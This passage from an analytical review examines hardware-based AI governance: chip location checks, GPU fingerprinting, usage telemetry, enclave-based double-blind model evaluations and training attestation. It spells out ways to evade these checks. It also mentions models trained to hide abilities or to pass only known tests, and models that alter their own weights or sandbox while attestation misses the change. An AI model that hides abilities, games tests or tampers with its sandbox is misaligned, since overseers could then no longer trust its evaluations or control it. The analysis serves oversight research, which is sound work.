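Taken literally, the demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" could be met only if chip makers and their customers deployed the system voluntarily. The associations' own members would then control whether the evidence ever existed. This seems a better objection than the Action Fund's charge of a Catch-22, because a standard of proof is unfair if those who benefit when it isn't met can prevent the test.

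A smaller trial would be a reasonable demand. Researchers could run signed, timed checks on a few thousand chips at several dozen sites, including some in Southeast Asia, and publish the share of chips that failed even though their declared locations were true. A separate team could get some of the chips, a budget for private network lines and permission to try to defeat the checks. The prototype took a few weeks to build, so this trial would probably take months, not years. It would also test the most important premises, which the H100 demonstration did not test.

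Such a review would need a deadline and a pass mark set in advance, or opponents could respond to each result by asking for another. Ideally, people who neither sell the chips nor campaign for the bill would run it. As the Action Fund describes it, the associations' "years of additional review" has none of these limits, so the suspicion that it is a delaying tactic is understandable.

Testing and legislating can also overlap, because the March text leaves up to a year between enactment and the first requirement, which is long enough for the trial. If the trial showed that signal timing was not good enough, Commerce could fall back on audits. However, the techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so on a strict reading, a method that engineers finish six months later would not qualify for the first requirement. Advocates therefore have a reason to call the technology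 ready now, while opponents can use the same wording to insist on proof before enactment.

Delay also allows smuggling that the mechanism would have stopped. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or nearly 19,000 a month. At that rate, they would take in about 112,000 chips during a six-month delay. Only the chips that the mechanism would have stopped count against the delay. That would be about 11,000 chips if it stopped a tenth of them, and close to none if smugglers could easily get around it. The Action Fund cites the scale of smuggling as a reason to skip a feasibility study, but the study would estimate what share of the chips the mechanism would stop.

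### Whether an evadable check is worth having

Avellar and Grunewald reply to doubts about cheating that a mechanism can be worth having even if it can be evaded. This is surely right in general. Governments still run tax audits, though the audits miss much fraud. A location check that forces smugglers to hire network engineers, lease private lines or keep chips offline makes smuggling slower and more expensive, so some people will give up.

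On this view, a prototype should help estimate how much it costs to fool the system and whether that cost rises with each chip. It does not have to show that nobody can fool the system. The Action Fund's figures for 2024 are 140,000 smuggled chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. Brass and Aarne's highest estimate for a private fibre line across one restricted border was $117,000 a month. If a single line can serve 1,000 chips, evasion costs $117 per chip per month, which would hardly deter a large smuggler. A small smuggler with 20 chips would pay $5,850 per chip per month and might well stop. If smugglers had to open each chip and extract its key, their costs would grow with the number of chips, which would deter large operations too. The H100 demonstration does not provide any of these figures.

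The argument also makes false alarms more important. A check that catches only some smugglers is useful if its alerts are worth following up. Suppose 2,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 have gone to China, and the check flags half of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 98,000, investigators get 1,000 true alerts and 980 false ones. About half the alerts are then real, which is a good rate for most investigations. If it flags 5% of the others, there are 4,900 false alerts and only about one alert in six is real. The Action Fund itself says that the Bureau of Industry and Security lacks the resources to stop smuggling, so the false alarm rate could determine whether anyone reads the alerts.

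Investigators want to know how many chips went to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company at the centre of the alleged diversion, and where those chips are now. McGuire writes that Huang could not or would not tell senators the number, and that investigators still have to work out which data centres in Southeast Asia the chips went to. Even a location check with errors of several hundred kilometres could have narrowed the search, if someone had recorded where the chips were expected to be and noticed which ones stopped reporting. It would not have revealed a Chinese company using chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, because their reported locations would have been correct.

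The case for a location check that smugglers can evade is strongest when the check is added to existing controls. The case weakens if officials relax those controls because they trust the check, and advocates hope for something like this. The Action Fund argues that tracking "allows expanded exports to trusted partners while preventing diversion". Suppose the United States exports 100,000 chips to a region and smugglers divert 10% of them, or 10,000. A location check halves the rate to 5%, and officials approve 300,000 chips because the check reassures them. Smugglers now get 15,000. The extra legal exports may or may not be valuable enough to justify that increase, but a regulator who plans to approve more sales because of the check needs much better evidence about cheating than one who only wants another source of leads.

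## Recognising a chip by its physical irregularities

A smuggler with physical access to a chip may be able to copy its attestation key, so better evidence about cheating would have to cover the key. Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a fingerprint of the silicon, which would leave no stored key to extract. Any two chips differ slightly because of how they are manufactured, and some of these differences affect timing, which software can measure.

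### How the fingerprint works

Before a chip is sold, a trusted party runs a fingerprinting program on it with many seeds (arbitrary numbers that change how the program runs) and records the results. After the sale, a server sends the chip one of these seeds. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the result, and the server checks that it matches the record and arrived in time.

The program sets up a race. A GPU contains many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, that run in parallel. An H200, a later chip in the H100's Hopper generation, has 132. After a warm-up, the program works roughly as follows.

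1. In each unit, the seed selects one thread (a single strand of computation) and a length of time for it to wait.
2. After waiting, each thread adds one to a counter that all the units share, and notes the number it found there. The numbers work like tickets in a shop, so they show the order of arrival.
3. The program repeats this over many rounds, with new threads and new waiting times. Every so often it makes all the units wait for one another.
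4. It joins the numbers from all the units into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

The order of arrival varies from chip to chip. Nvidia does not publish how its chips work inside, so Tee and Happel refined the program by trial and error, without understanding in detail why the order varies.

Like a nonce in ordinary attestation, a fresh seed stops the chip's owner from reusing an old answer. But a server can make up a nonce on the spot, whereas it can use a seed only if someone has already recorded that chip's answer to it. The record must also stay secret, because anyone who stole it could look up the right answer for every chip in it. A verifier that relies on signatures avoids this risk because it needs to store only public keys.

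### The test on 24 chips

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, which gave 480 fingerprints. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the record and the other two as later checks. They compared fingerprints by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers, and matched each check to the record with the smallest total.

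A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Most errors came from occasional runs that differed a lot from others on the same chip, so Tee and Happel also tried running the program twice and keeping the better match, which raised accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with 8 chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

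This is a strong result for a proof of concept, but the interval is probably too narrow as a guide to new chips. It is what 240 independent, error-free trials would give, whereas these trials all came from the same 24 chips. If each chip counts as one trial, 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%.

The test also covered only identification. Tee and Happel did not time signals or estimate locations, and nobody tried to cheat.

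### Run time and distance

Timing may be the harder problem. Signing a nonce takes little time, but one run of the fingerprinting program takes about 2.9 seconds, and the server has to subtract those seconds from the total time before it can calculate a distance.

Suppose the server's figure for the run time is uncertain by 1%, or 29 ms. At fibre speed, each millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance, so the chip could be 2,900 km farther away than it appears, about twice the distance from Osaka to Shanghai. The limit for ruling out Qingdao from Seoul is 6 ms, so the server would have to know the run time to much better than 0.2%.

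Tee and Happel note that an adversary could hide extra distance in the normal variation between runs, or gain time by optimising the program or overclocking the chip. They do not report how much the run time varied. GPU clock speeds commonly vary by more than 1% with temperature and power draw, so a margin of 29 ms does not seem pessimistic.

Someone might also be able to cheat without a faster chip. Fingerprints differ slightly from run to run, so the server has to accept approximate matches. A cheat could skip the last 1% of the rounds, fill in typical values and gain the same 29 ms. A shorter program would reduce these margins. If it took 100 ms, a 1% uncertainty would correspond to only 100 km, but fewer rounds would probably make the fingerprints harder to tell apart.

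### From 24 chips to a million

Tee and Happel say the method needs validation on more chips and seeds, and that a larger fleet would probably require more fingerprints per chip. The confidence interval allows an error rate of 1.5%, which in a fleet of a million chips would mean 15,000 wrong results in every round of checks. If the errors are random, running the program a few more times would correct most of them, but a chip whose fingerprint has permanently changed would fail every time.

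An error rate measured on 24 chips may not hold for a larger fleet, because matching a fingerprint against a million records is harder than matching it against 24. The server could confuse any of 276 pairs among 24 chips, and any of about 500 billion pairs among a million. If one pair in a million were too similar to distinguish, a test on 24 chips would almost certainly miss the problem, but each chip in a fleet of a million would have about one double on average.

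A server that knows which chip should be answering can compare the reply with that chip's record alone. It needs a cut-off for how close the match must be, strict enough to reject other chips but loose enough to accept the correct chip on its occasional bad runs. Tee and Happel show that distances between runs on the same chip are generally smaller than distances between chips, but they do not give error rates for any cut-off.

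Earlier work gives some idea of how accuracy might fall as the number of chips grows. Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) introduced the shared-counter method in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* to show that websites could track visitors through their graphics chips. Their classifier picked the right device out of 500 in 70% of cases. Tee and Happel's program is more refined and does not have to run inside a web browser, so scale does not explain the whole gap between its 98.8% accuracy and this 70%. Laor and Oren, in *LockedApart*, tried a similar race on six identical Nvidia GPUs and left larger groups to future work.

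Registration would be a burden too. Each of the 20 or so exchanges in a timing check would need an unused seed, so weekly checks would use about 1,040 seeds a year. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the test, registering a chip would take the maker nearly seven hours for each year of service.

The fingerprint also has to last as long as the chip. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycling and temperature among the conditions that still need testing. In an encouraging result for a related method, Hohentanner and colleagues analysed more than two million fingerprints and found that accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions. But nobody has shown that an H200's fingerprint survives several years of heavy use in a data centre.

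### Imitating a chip

The scheme is secure only if nobody can produce the right fingerprint in time without the chip. Tee and Happel expect that establishing this would take several rounds of red teaming, helped by inside knowledge of how the GPUs work.

The history of similar devices is discouraging. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on manufacturing differences, and engineers have long tried to build ones that nobody can imitate. In a simple version, two signals race along parallel paths. The input, called a challenge, determines where the paths cross, and the output is one bit recording which signal won. The result depends on a weighted sum of small delays, one for each stage of the path, so someone who sees enough challenges and outputs can learn the weights and predict the output for other challenges.

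More complicated designs have mostly delayed machine learning attacks. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, mention one design proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020, and another that lasted from 2020 to 2024. They add that designs often do well on statistical tests of uniqueness and randomness shortly before being broken. A new design may also seem secure only because existing attacks do not fit it.

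The GPU race is much more complex than these circuits, and it returns a long list instead of one bit, so it may be harder to predict. But the owner can practise on the real chip. Each run takes 2.9 seconds, so if seeds are 32-bit numbers, as the simplified published code suggests, trying them all would take one chip almost 400 years. However, the owner could collect about 30,000 examples a day and train a model on them. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends testing PUFs with this kind of attack and reporting how many examples it needs. Tee and Happel have not done so for their fingerprint.

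They suggest keeping many different fingerprinting programs, some of them secret, so that a cheat who beats one may still be caught by another. This would help, but someone has to run each program on a chip before the chip leaves trusted hands. A program invented later would not work for chips already in use unless a trusted party could measure them again.

### Topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay, whose network measurements located a rented B200, combine such measurements with a different kind of fingerprint, a map of how long each processing unit takes to fetch data from different parts of memory. They want people who rent GPUs to be able to check a provider's claims without relying on a key from Nvidia. Their program measures the delays, and a small file called a "topology certificate" holds a summary of the map, the network measurements, and hashes of the code and settings. Anyone can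 check this file without a GPU.

The map distinguishes types of chip well. An H200's memory system has two halves of 66 units each. A B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon with 74 units each, and fetching data across the join takes 30 extra clock cycles. The V100, an older chip, shows no such division, so a provider would struggle to pass one off as a B200.

The evidence that the map identifies individual chips is weaker. The map of one RTX 5090, a Blackwell chip, barely changed during six hours at full load. The program also distinguished two chips with 100% accuracy, but they were different products with different numbers of units. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for evidence about chips of the same model.

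In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) compared two L40 data-centre GPUs. The average cache delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern of delays across each chip's processing units differed enough for a classifier to tell the two chips apart every time. However, the comparison covered only two chips, and they ran different drivers.

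Alpay and Alpay name the provider as the adversary, since it might substitute another chip, lie about the site or replay old evidence. None of their tests included a provider that did any of this, and the 11 decoys in the B200 location test were only points on a map.

Alpay and Alpay also argue that the fingerprint would stop a proxy from answering for a chip elsewhere, because the proxy's own map would be different. They did not test this, and a proxy could get around it by sending a copy of the chip's map. A host who controls the machine could record that copy, because the map stays the same, which is also what makes it useful as an identity. The copy could be small, since Alpay and Başaran found that a simple formula, with two numbers for each unit and two for each part of memory, reproduces 98% of the variation in an L40's map. Alpay and Alpay themselves describe the certificate as a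 check for "cooperative hosts".

### Timing and memory telemetry

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) ask in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* whether an outsider can tell how heavily a GPU is being used when neither the chip nor the machine around it can be trusted. They tried four probes on two types of Nvidia GPU, the T4 and the H100. Three of the probes give the GPU a calculation: a hash puzzle, a large matrix multiplication, or a chain of steps that it must carry out in order. The GPU takes longer to answer if it is also running an AI model.

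In the fourth probe, the verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a hash that requires reading it. An owner who has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model will answer late. On an H100 with 60 GB of test data, the delay was more than 350 ms. A delay that long is easy to detect over an internet connection, so this probe needs far less precise timing than a location check.

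Monfared and colleagues staged the violations themselves by putting the data in the wrong memory or running language models at the same time. They also tried accessing the data in advance to speed up the reply, and could still detect the difference. But no test included an adversary who knew the method and was free to look for ways around it, which the researchers leave to future work. They also did not measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses violations.

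The probes could not replace a key in a location check either. Monfared and colleagues identify a GPU's model from small rounding differences in its arithmetic, but these differences do not distinguish one H100 from another. A smuggler could therefore leave one H100 behind to respond to the checks meant for the others.

Researchers can test against deliberate cheating even at this early stage. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 680 recordings of one H200's power supply while disguising training as ordinary use of a model. Their detector caught the hardest disguise 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% of the time with an extra rule aimed at that disguise.

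## Testing AI models inside secure enclaves

Measuring a chip's timing or power use can help identify what kind of work it is doing, but not whether the model running on it gives dangerous answers. Someone has to test the model for that, preferably someone other than its developer. Outside testers and developers both have information they want to keep from each other, so several groups have tried testing models inside secure enclaves. One trial used a commercial model and test questions that the developer was not supposed to see, so it went further than the public demonstration of location checks on the H100.

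### Two parties with secrets

Test questions lose much of their value once the developer has them. The developer might deliberately train a model on them, or they might slip into the training data from a log file. Trask and colleagues cite research that, on their reading, found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for hardware that can prove claims about how people use AI chips, also raises the possibility that a developer could train a model to hide an ability, or to behave safely, only on the tests the developer knows about.

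An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary online interface sends the developer every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep logs, but the evaluator has no good way to check. Alternatively, the developer could give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to run elsewhere. But weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

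An enclave alone protects one user from the machine's operator, but here two users of the same machine also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs who is richer and deletes everything. Each then uses attestation to check that an enclave is running that program before sending it their balance.

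Testing a model is harder because each side also brings code it may not want to show. A commercial model's code contains trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list allows basic operations such as adding arrays of numbers, but nothing that can send data over a network. A program checks the hidden parts against the list, so the evaluator can approve code it cannot read.

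Restricting code to arithmetic can prevent leaks, but it doesn't guarantee a fair test, because the code could still recognise a test question and make the model answer more cautiously.

### The procedure

The full procedure uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, to handle the uploads and approvals. It has seven steps.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test and gather what they need for it.
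2. One of them launches an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or test, with the right format but invented content. The other party uses this to write and try out its own code.
5. Each uploads its real model or questions, along with its code, over an encrypted connection.
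6. Each reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code once both have approved, and releases the result to whichever of them they chose beforehand. The enclave then shuts down.

### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined tried an earlier form of this procedure in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body, and the AI developer Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a server at each organisation and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an H100.

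The test used public substitutes for both sides' secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for AISI's confidential data. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run.

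The organisers wanted to study how two organisations might jointly approve a computation on private data, and they write that the pilot was "not about the attestation process". They proposed to judge the method by how far the participants trusted it, how easy it was to use and how long the approvals took. They do not report any attempt to extract the data, and an attempt would have shown little because the data and the model were public. The participants could also read all the code, because the organisers did not try to hide the model's design.

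The pilot soon became evidence in policy arguments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* states that mutually private evaluation "has already been prototyped", presumably referring to this pilot. OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations* reports that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, featured the work with AISI in a policy brief, and says this underscores that such methods are viable. These statements are fair if they mean that two organisations can complete the procedure, but they don't show that either would trust it with something valuable. OpenMined was more reserved later. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the 2024 work fell short of the main goal, which was for two organisations to protect assets that were actually confidential.

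### The 2026 evaluations of Gemini

Google DeepMind and its partners announced in August 2026 that they had reached that goal. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described on release as the fastest and cheapest of its Gemini 2.5 models. AVERI used questions that no model had processed before, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test on the same model, using its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

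The real weights ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, beside an Intel processor with its own enclave. For its test, AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report and took no payment. Nobody published a score, which is reasonable for a trial of the method, but outsiders therefore cannot see whether Gemini did worse on the unseen questions than on familiar ones. That comparison would have been a good indication of how much the secrecy matters.

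Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the result for Google DeepMind without qualification. They write that evaluators and developers used to face a trade-off over who would take the risk, and that double-blind evaluations "eliminate this compromise" because "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues are more careful in their technical paper, where they acknowledge three gaps that each weaken the claim about Google.

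The evaluators could not inspect all of the code, because Gemini relies on Google's own versions of some functions and replacing them all with open-source ones would have been too much work for the project. The program that checks hidden code against the approved list could not cover those functions either. AVERI knew this and accepted it, but the gap affects the main guarantee, because the list is supposed to stop the developer's code from leaking the questions. The model exchanged data with the other software through local sockets, which connect programs on one machine. That may have limited what the model could send elsewhere, though the paper does not present the sockets as a safeguard.

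Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because each build uses private signing keys that only Google has. The system is part of Confidential Space, Google's product for running enclaves that several parties share. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process, but AVERI still had to take it largely on trust that the expected hash was produced from the published code.

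Some of the software beneath the operating system is closed too. The security firm CENSUS tested a preview version of the same type of machine, with an Intel processor and H100s, in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). Attestation worked as expected, and the testers could reproduce the hash of the machine's starting firmware with a Google tool, but part of the firmware's source code was closed. The GPU's kernel module is the only open-source component on the Nvidia side, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

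Lastly, the pilot relied on Google's own services to sign the attestation report and to verify it.

### When the model's owner runs the cloud

Enclaves depend on the cloud provider and the hardware maker not colluding. Usually the cloud provider has little to gain from its customers' data, but in this pilot Google owned the model under test, ran the machine, published the expected hashes, and signed and checked the report. If AVERI relied on the verdict of Google's service, Google could have read the questions without Intel's or Nvidia's help by having that service return a false verdict.

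Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes a trust model in which a program's author, its operator and the data owners all distrust one another. This suits two hospitals that want to pool patient records on Google's machines, but it suits an evaluator less well when Google, which runs the machines, is also one of the data owners.

There is no sign that Google cheated, and the arrangement still has value, though how much depends on the kind of leak the evaluator is worried about. The enclave protects strongly against accidents, such as a log of test questions ending up in a training set, because the questions never pass through Google's ordinary systems in readable form. It also makes cheating harder for a dishonest employee, who would have to tamper with a system that other employees maintain. The evaluator depends mostly on Google's reputation, as it would with a contract,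 to rule out cheating by the company itself, though that would still take more people and more deliberate steps than reading a log.

One remedy is for someone else to verify the report. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to assess Confidential Space, including a setup that uses Intel's verification service instead of Google's, with the confidential data stored on Amazon. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) found no major vulnerabilities and concluded that this setup removes the need for implicit trust in Google. However, it does not list GPUs or PySyft among the things tested.

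Pey and colleagues' own threat model also shows that some dependence on Google remains, because Intel's service compares each report with reference values that Google signs. Someone who altered those values could get Intel to accept modified firmware. The researchers suggest that Google require several people to approve each change, which would help protect against a single malicious employee but not against Google itself.

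They also found that a user on the evaluator's side who leaves out one check when setting up access could release confidential data to a debug version of the system, which allows remote login. No existing control prevented this, so they recommend clearer guidance for users.

Google Cloud has announced support for Intel's verifier in Confidential Space on its C3 machines, but the Gemini pilot used an A3 machine. CENSUS had already used Intel's service to check reports from A3 machines outside Confidential Space, so verifying the processor independently seems to require mainly engineering work.

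Another remedy is to use a cloud that belongs to neither party, as the 2024 pilot did. The developer would then have to move its weights out of its own data centres. The 2026 pilot does not show that Google would accept this, because the weights stayed on Google's machines. A developer that already rents its computers from a cloud company would give up less.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says that the technology lacks security certifications and has known vulnerabilities, but can make attacks by the machine's host more difficult and adds useful protection on top of other measures. This assessment seems about right for the Gemini pilot too.

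### Whether attestation would stop a model that misbehaves

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help evaluators test very capable models on skills such as hacking. Such a model might try to alter its own weights, the test software or the sandbox software that restricts what it can reach. They write that the enclave's hash would then no longer match and "the instance would immediately come to a halt".

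Attestation mostly records the state of software at start-up. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes Google's reports as containing start-up events and configuration. If a model changes a program that is already running, the recorded hash stays the same, so it does not reveal the change.

Intel's enclaves have registers that can record changes after start-up, as CENSUS describes, but a register holds only what a program measures and writes to it. To catch the model changing its weights or the test software, a monitor that the model could not reach would have to keep hashing both. Someone outside would have to keep requesting new reports, and another program would have to shut the machine down when a hash changed. The pilot's paper describes none of these. Even with all of them, the model could act between two reports.

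An enclave is also designed to keep the operator out, not to contain the model, so evaluators still need a sandbox. The enclave may even make oversight harder, because the tools operators normally use to watch a running program do not work inside it. Evaluators who test dangerous abilities would need to build their monitoring into the code that both sides approve.

### Connecting the test to the model that customers use

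The seven steps don't show that the weights in the enclave are the ones the developer's customers use. An evaluator could roughly check this by sending harmless questions to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers, but the developer could still change the model afterwards.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for testing a model in an enclave and later showing customers that their answers come from a model with the reported score. The enclave hashes the model and the test, runs the test, and signs a statement linking the hashes to the score, which it publishes in a public log. When the provider later offers the model to customers, it loads the weights into another enclave, which stops if their hash does not match the log. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that a model with this score produced it.

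The procedure also lets an enclave compress a model and certify that the compressed version came from the original. The provider can then test the compressed version and offer the original to customers. This saves memory, but the two may behave differently. In the researchers' tests, a compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the original, although other settings differed too. A regulator testing for dangerous abilities should probably not accept the compressed version as a substitute for the original.

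Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. At the enclave's speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about nine minutes.

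In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, using the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU. The 21.7-fold cost they report compares the GPU with a processor that has no enclave. They expect a version with a GPU enclave to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not build that version.

Amazon supplied both the cloud and the root of trust for this prototype, whereas in Google's pilot the processor's root of trust came from Intel. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that each user can choose which one to trust. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but it gives the secrets more places to leak, since breaking any one enclave would expose both the weights and the questions. They argue that their procedure is secure because of its design and do not report any attacks on the prototype.

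### Looking inside a large model

All of these trials tested a model by its answers. Some evaluators also want to examine its internal calculations, which might reveal abilities that the model does not show when asked. Pour Demain has tried this inside enclaves with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute that copies out a model's internal signals as it runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), writing for Tinfoil, which hosted the test, describe it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*.

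The tool worked inside the enclave, but confidential computing slowed it down a lot. McCann-Sayles and Verma report an overhead of 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and 38.3% for another run whose model they don't name. Without the tool, the overhead on GLM-5.1 was 6.7%.

The difference comes from the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Normally, the software records the hundreds of instructions that produce one token and then replays them with a single command. The tool cannot copy signals out during a replay, so it turns this shortcut off, and the CPU has to send the instructions one at a time. Confidential computing slows traffic between the two chips, so the extra traffic adds more delay. In the unnamed run, turning off the shortcut without attaching the tool caused an overhead of 33.1%. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could keep the shortcut for the layers the evaluator is not examining.

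Most of the total slowdown comes from the tool, which made the model about 3.5 times slower in the same run even with confidential computing off. An evaluator who can accept that will probably accept the further third that the enclave adds.

The eight-GPU test is useful evidence about size, since the Gemini pilot fitted on one GPU. But McCann-Sayles and Verma don't mention any developer contributing secret weights, so the test shows that the software runs but not that a developer would agree to it. They also don't explain how the GPUs protected the data they sent to one another, which matters because chips of this generation don't encrypt the direct link between them.

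*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a similar kind of access. It calls the underlying enclave technology "production-ready" but says the layer for examining models still has to be built and tested. The first claim is debatable. Companies do sell services that run on enclaves, but that doesn't mean enclaves are ready to protect a leading model's weights from a determined thief.

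### Measured and quoted overheads

Reports on both OpenMined pilots state that enclaves slow a GPU by less than 5%, but neither pilot measured this. The 2026 paper takes the number from a 2023 Nvidia blog post. Nvidia has since said that its Blackwell chips give "nearly identical throughput" with confidential computing on. Tinfoil (2026) looked for public measurements on Blackwell chips to compare with this claim but found none.

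| Test | Comparison | Overhead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2026 pilots | GPU with and without confidential computing | Under 5% | Quoted |
| GLM-5.1, ordinary use | Same | 6.7% | Measured |
| GLM-5.1 with vllm-lens | Same | 33.4% | Measured |
| *Attestable Audits* | CPU with and without an enclave | 2.2 times the cost | Measured |

Tinfoil sells enclave services, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the overhead figures for GLM-5.1. These figures and Nvidia's can both be right, because overhead depends heavily on how often the CPU and GPU exchange data. A figure from one kind of work can therefore be badly wrong for another.

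*OpenPcc* (2026), an academic system for private use of AI models, separates software overhead from hardware overhead more carefully. Its developers ran an 8-billion-parameter model on Intel's enclave technology and an H100. Their own software added time to each request beyond the hardware's overhead, equal to a single-digit percentage of the time the GPU spent on the calculation.

These overheads are unlikely to decide whether enclave testing is feasible. An overhead of a third would lengthen a ten-hour test to a little over 13 hours, which would deter few evaluators. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is the human work of legal agreements and code review. They don't say how long this work took for Gemini, which would have been more useful to the next evaluator than the figure from Nvidia.

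### From 2024 to 2026

The biggest change in the second OpenMined pilot was that both sides had something to lose. Google's legal and security staff agreed to load commercial weights into the system, and MLCommons contributed questions that it could not have reused if they had leaked. The 2024 pilot was meant to explore whether organisations would accept the procedure, and this is good evidence that they will.

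But real secrets also made the setup harder to check. In the 2024 test, both parties could read all the code because none of it was confidential, and the enclave ran on the cloud of a company that was not part of the test. In the 2026 test, some of the code stayed hidden even from the program meant to check it, and the enclave ran on the developer's cloud.

Governments are taking an interest too. In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the two will study evaluations that keep models, data or benchmarks confidential, and will use the results to inform voluntary standards. It reports no results yet. MINT Research notes that an Illinois law will require large AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028, and that AVERI wants policymakers to be ambitious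 in requiring deep and secure access for auditors.

Regular audits of leading models would need more than the pilots have tested. Trask and colleagues say such models need clusters of many machines, and they plan to extend the method to clusters next. The 2024 pilot's organisers had already warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster might leak information about a model, and called for research on this risk.

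Neither pilot reported an attempt to steal the secrets. A direct test would not be hard to arrange. An evaluator could upload invented questions, and a team inside the developer's company could spend a month trying to recover them, using the access that the company's cloud engineers normally have. Since the questions would be worthless, a successful theft would do no harm.

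## Attesting how a model was trained

Both OpenMined pilots examined a finished model, but some rules depend on how the developer trained the model. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets extra duties for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. A training attestation would provide one. It gives outsiders checkable evidence that a stated training run produced a particular model.

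### What an inspector could learn

Training adjusts a model's weights in many steps. At each step, a program takes a batch of data, calculates which direction of change in the weights would most reduce the model's errors, and moves them slightly that way. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that developers keep a "training transcript" of this process, containing the settings, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.

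An inspector who knew that a transcript was truthful could check:

- the amount of computing, and so whether the run passed a legal threshold
- the data, such as whether it included code for exploiting security flaws
- the method, such as how much of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs
- omitted steps, such as safety training that the developer claimed but skipped.

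In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) add that an auditor who knows the training data can choose better tests for the finished model.

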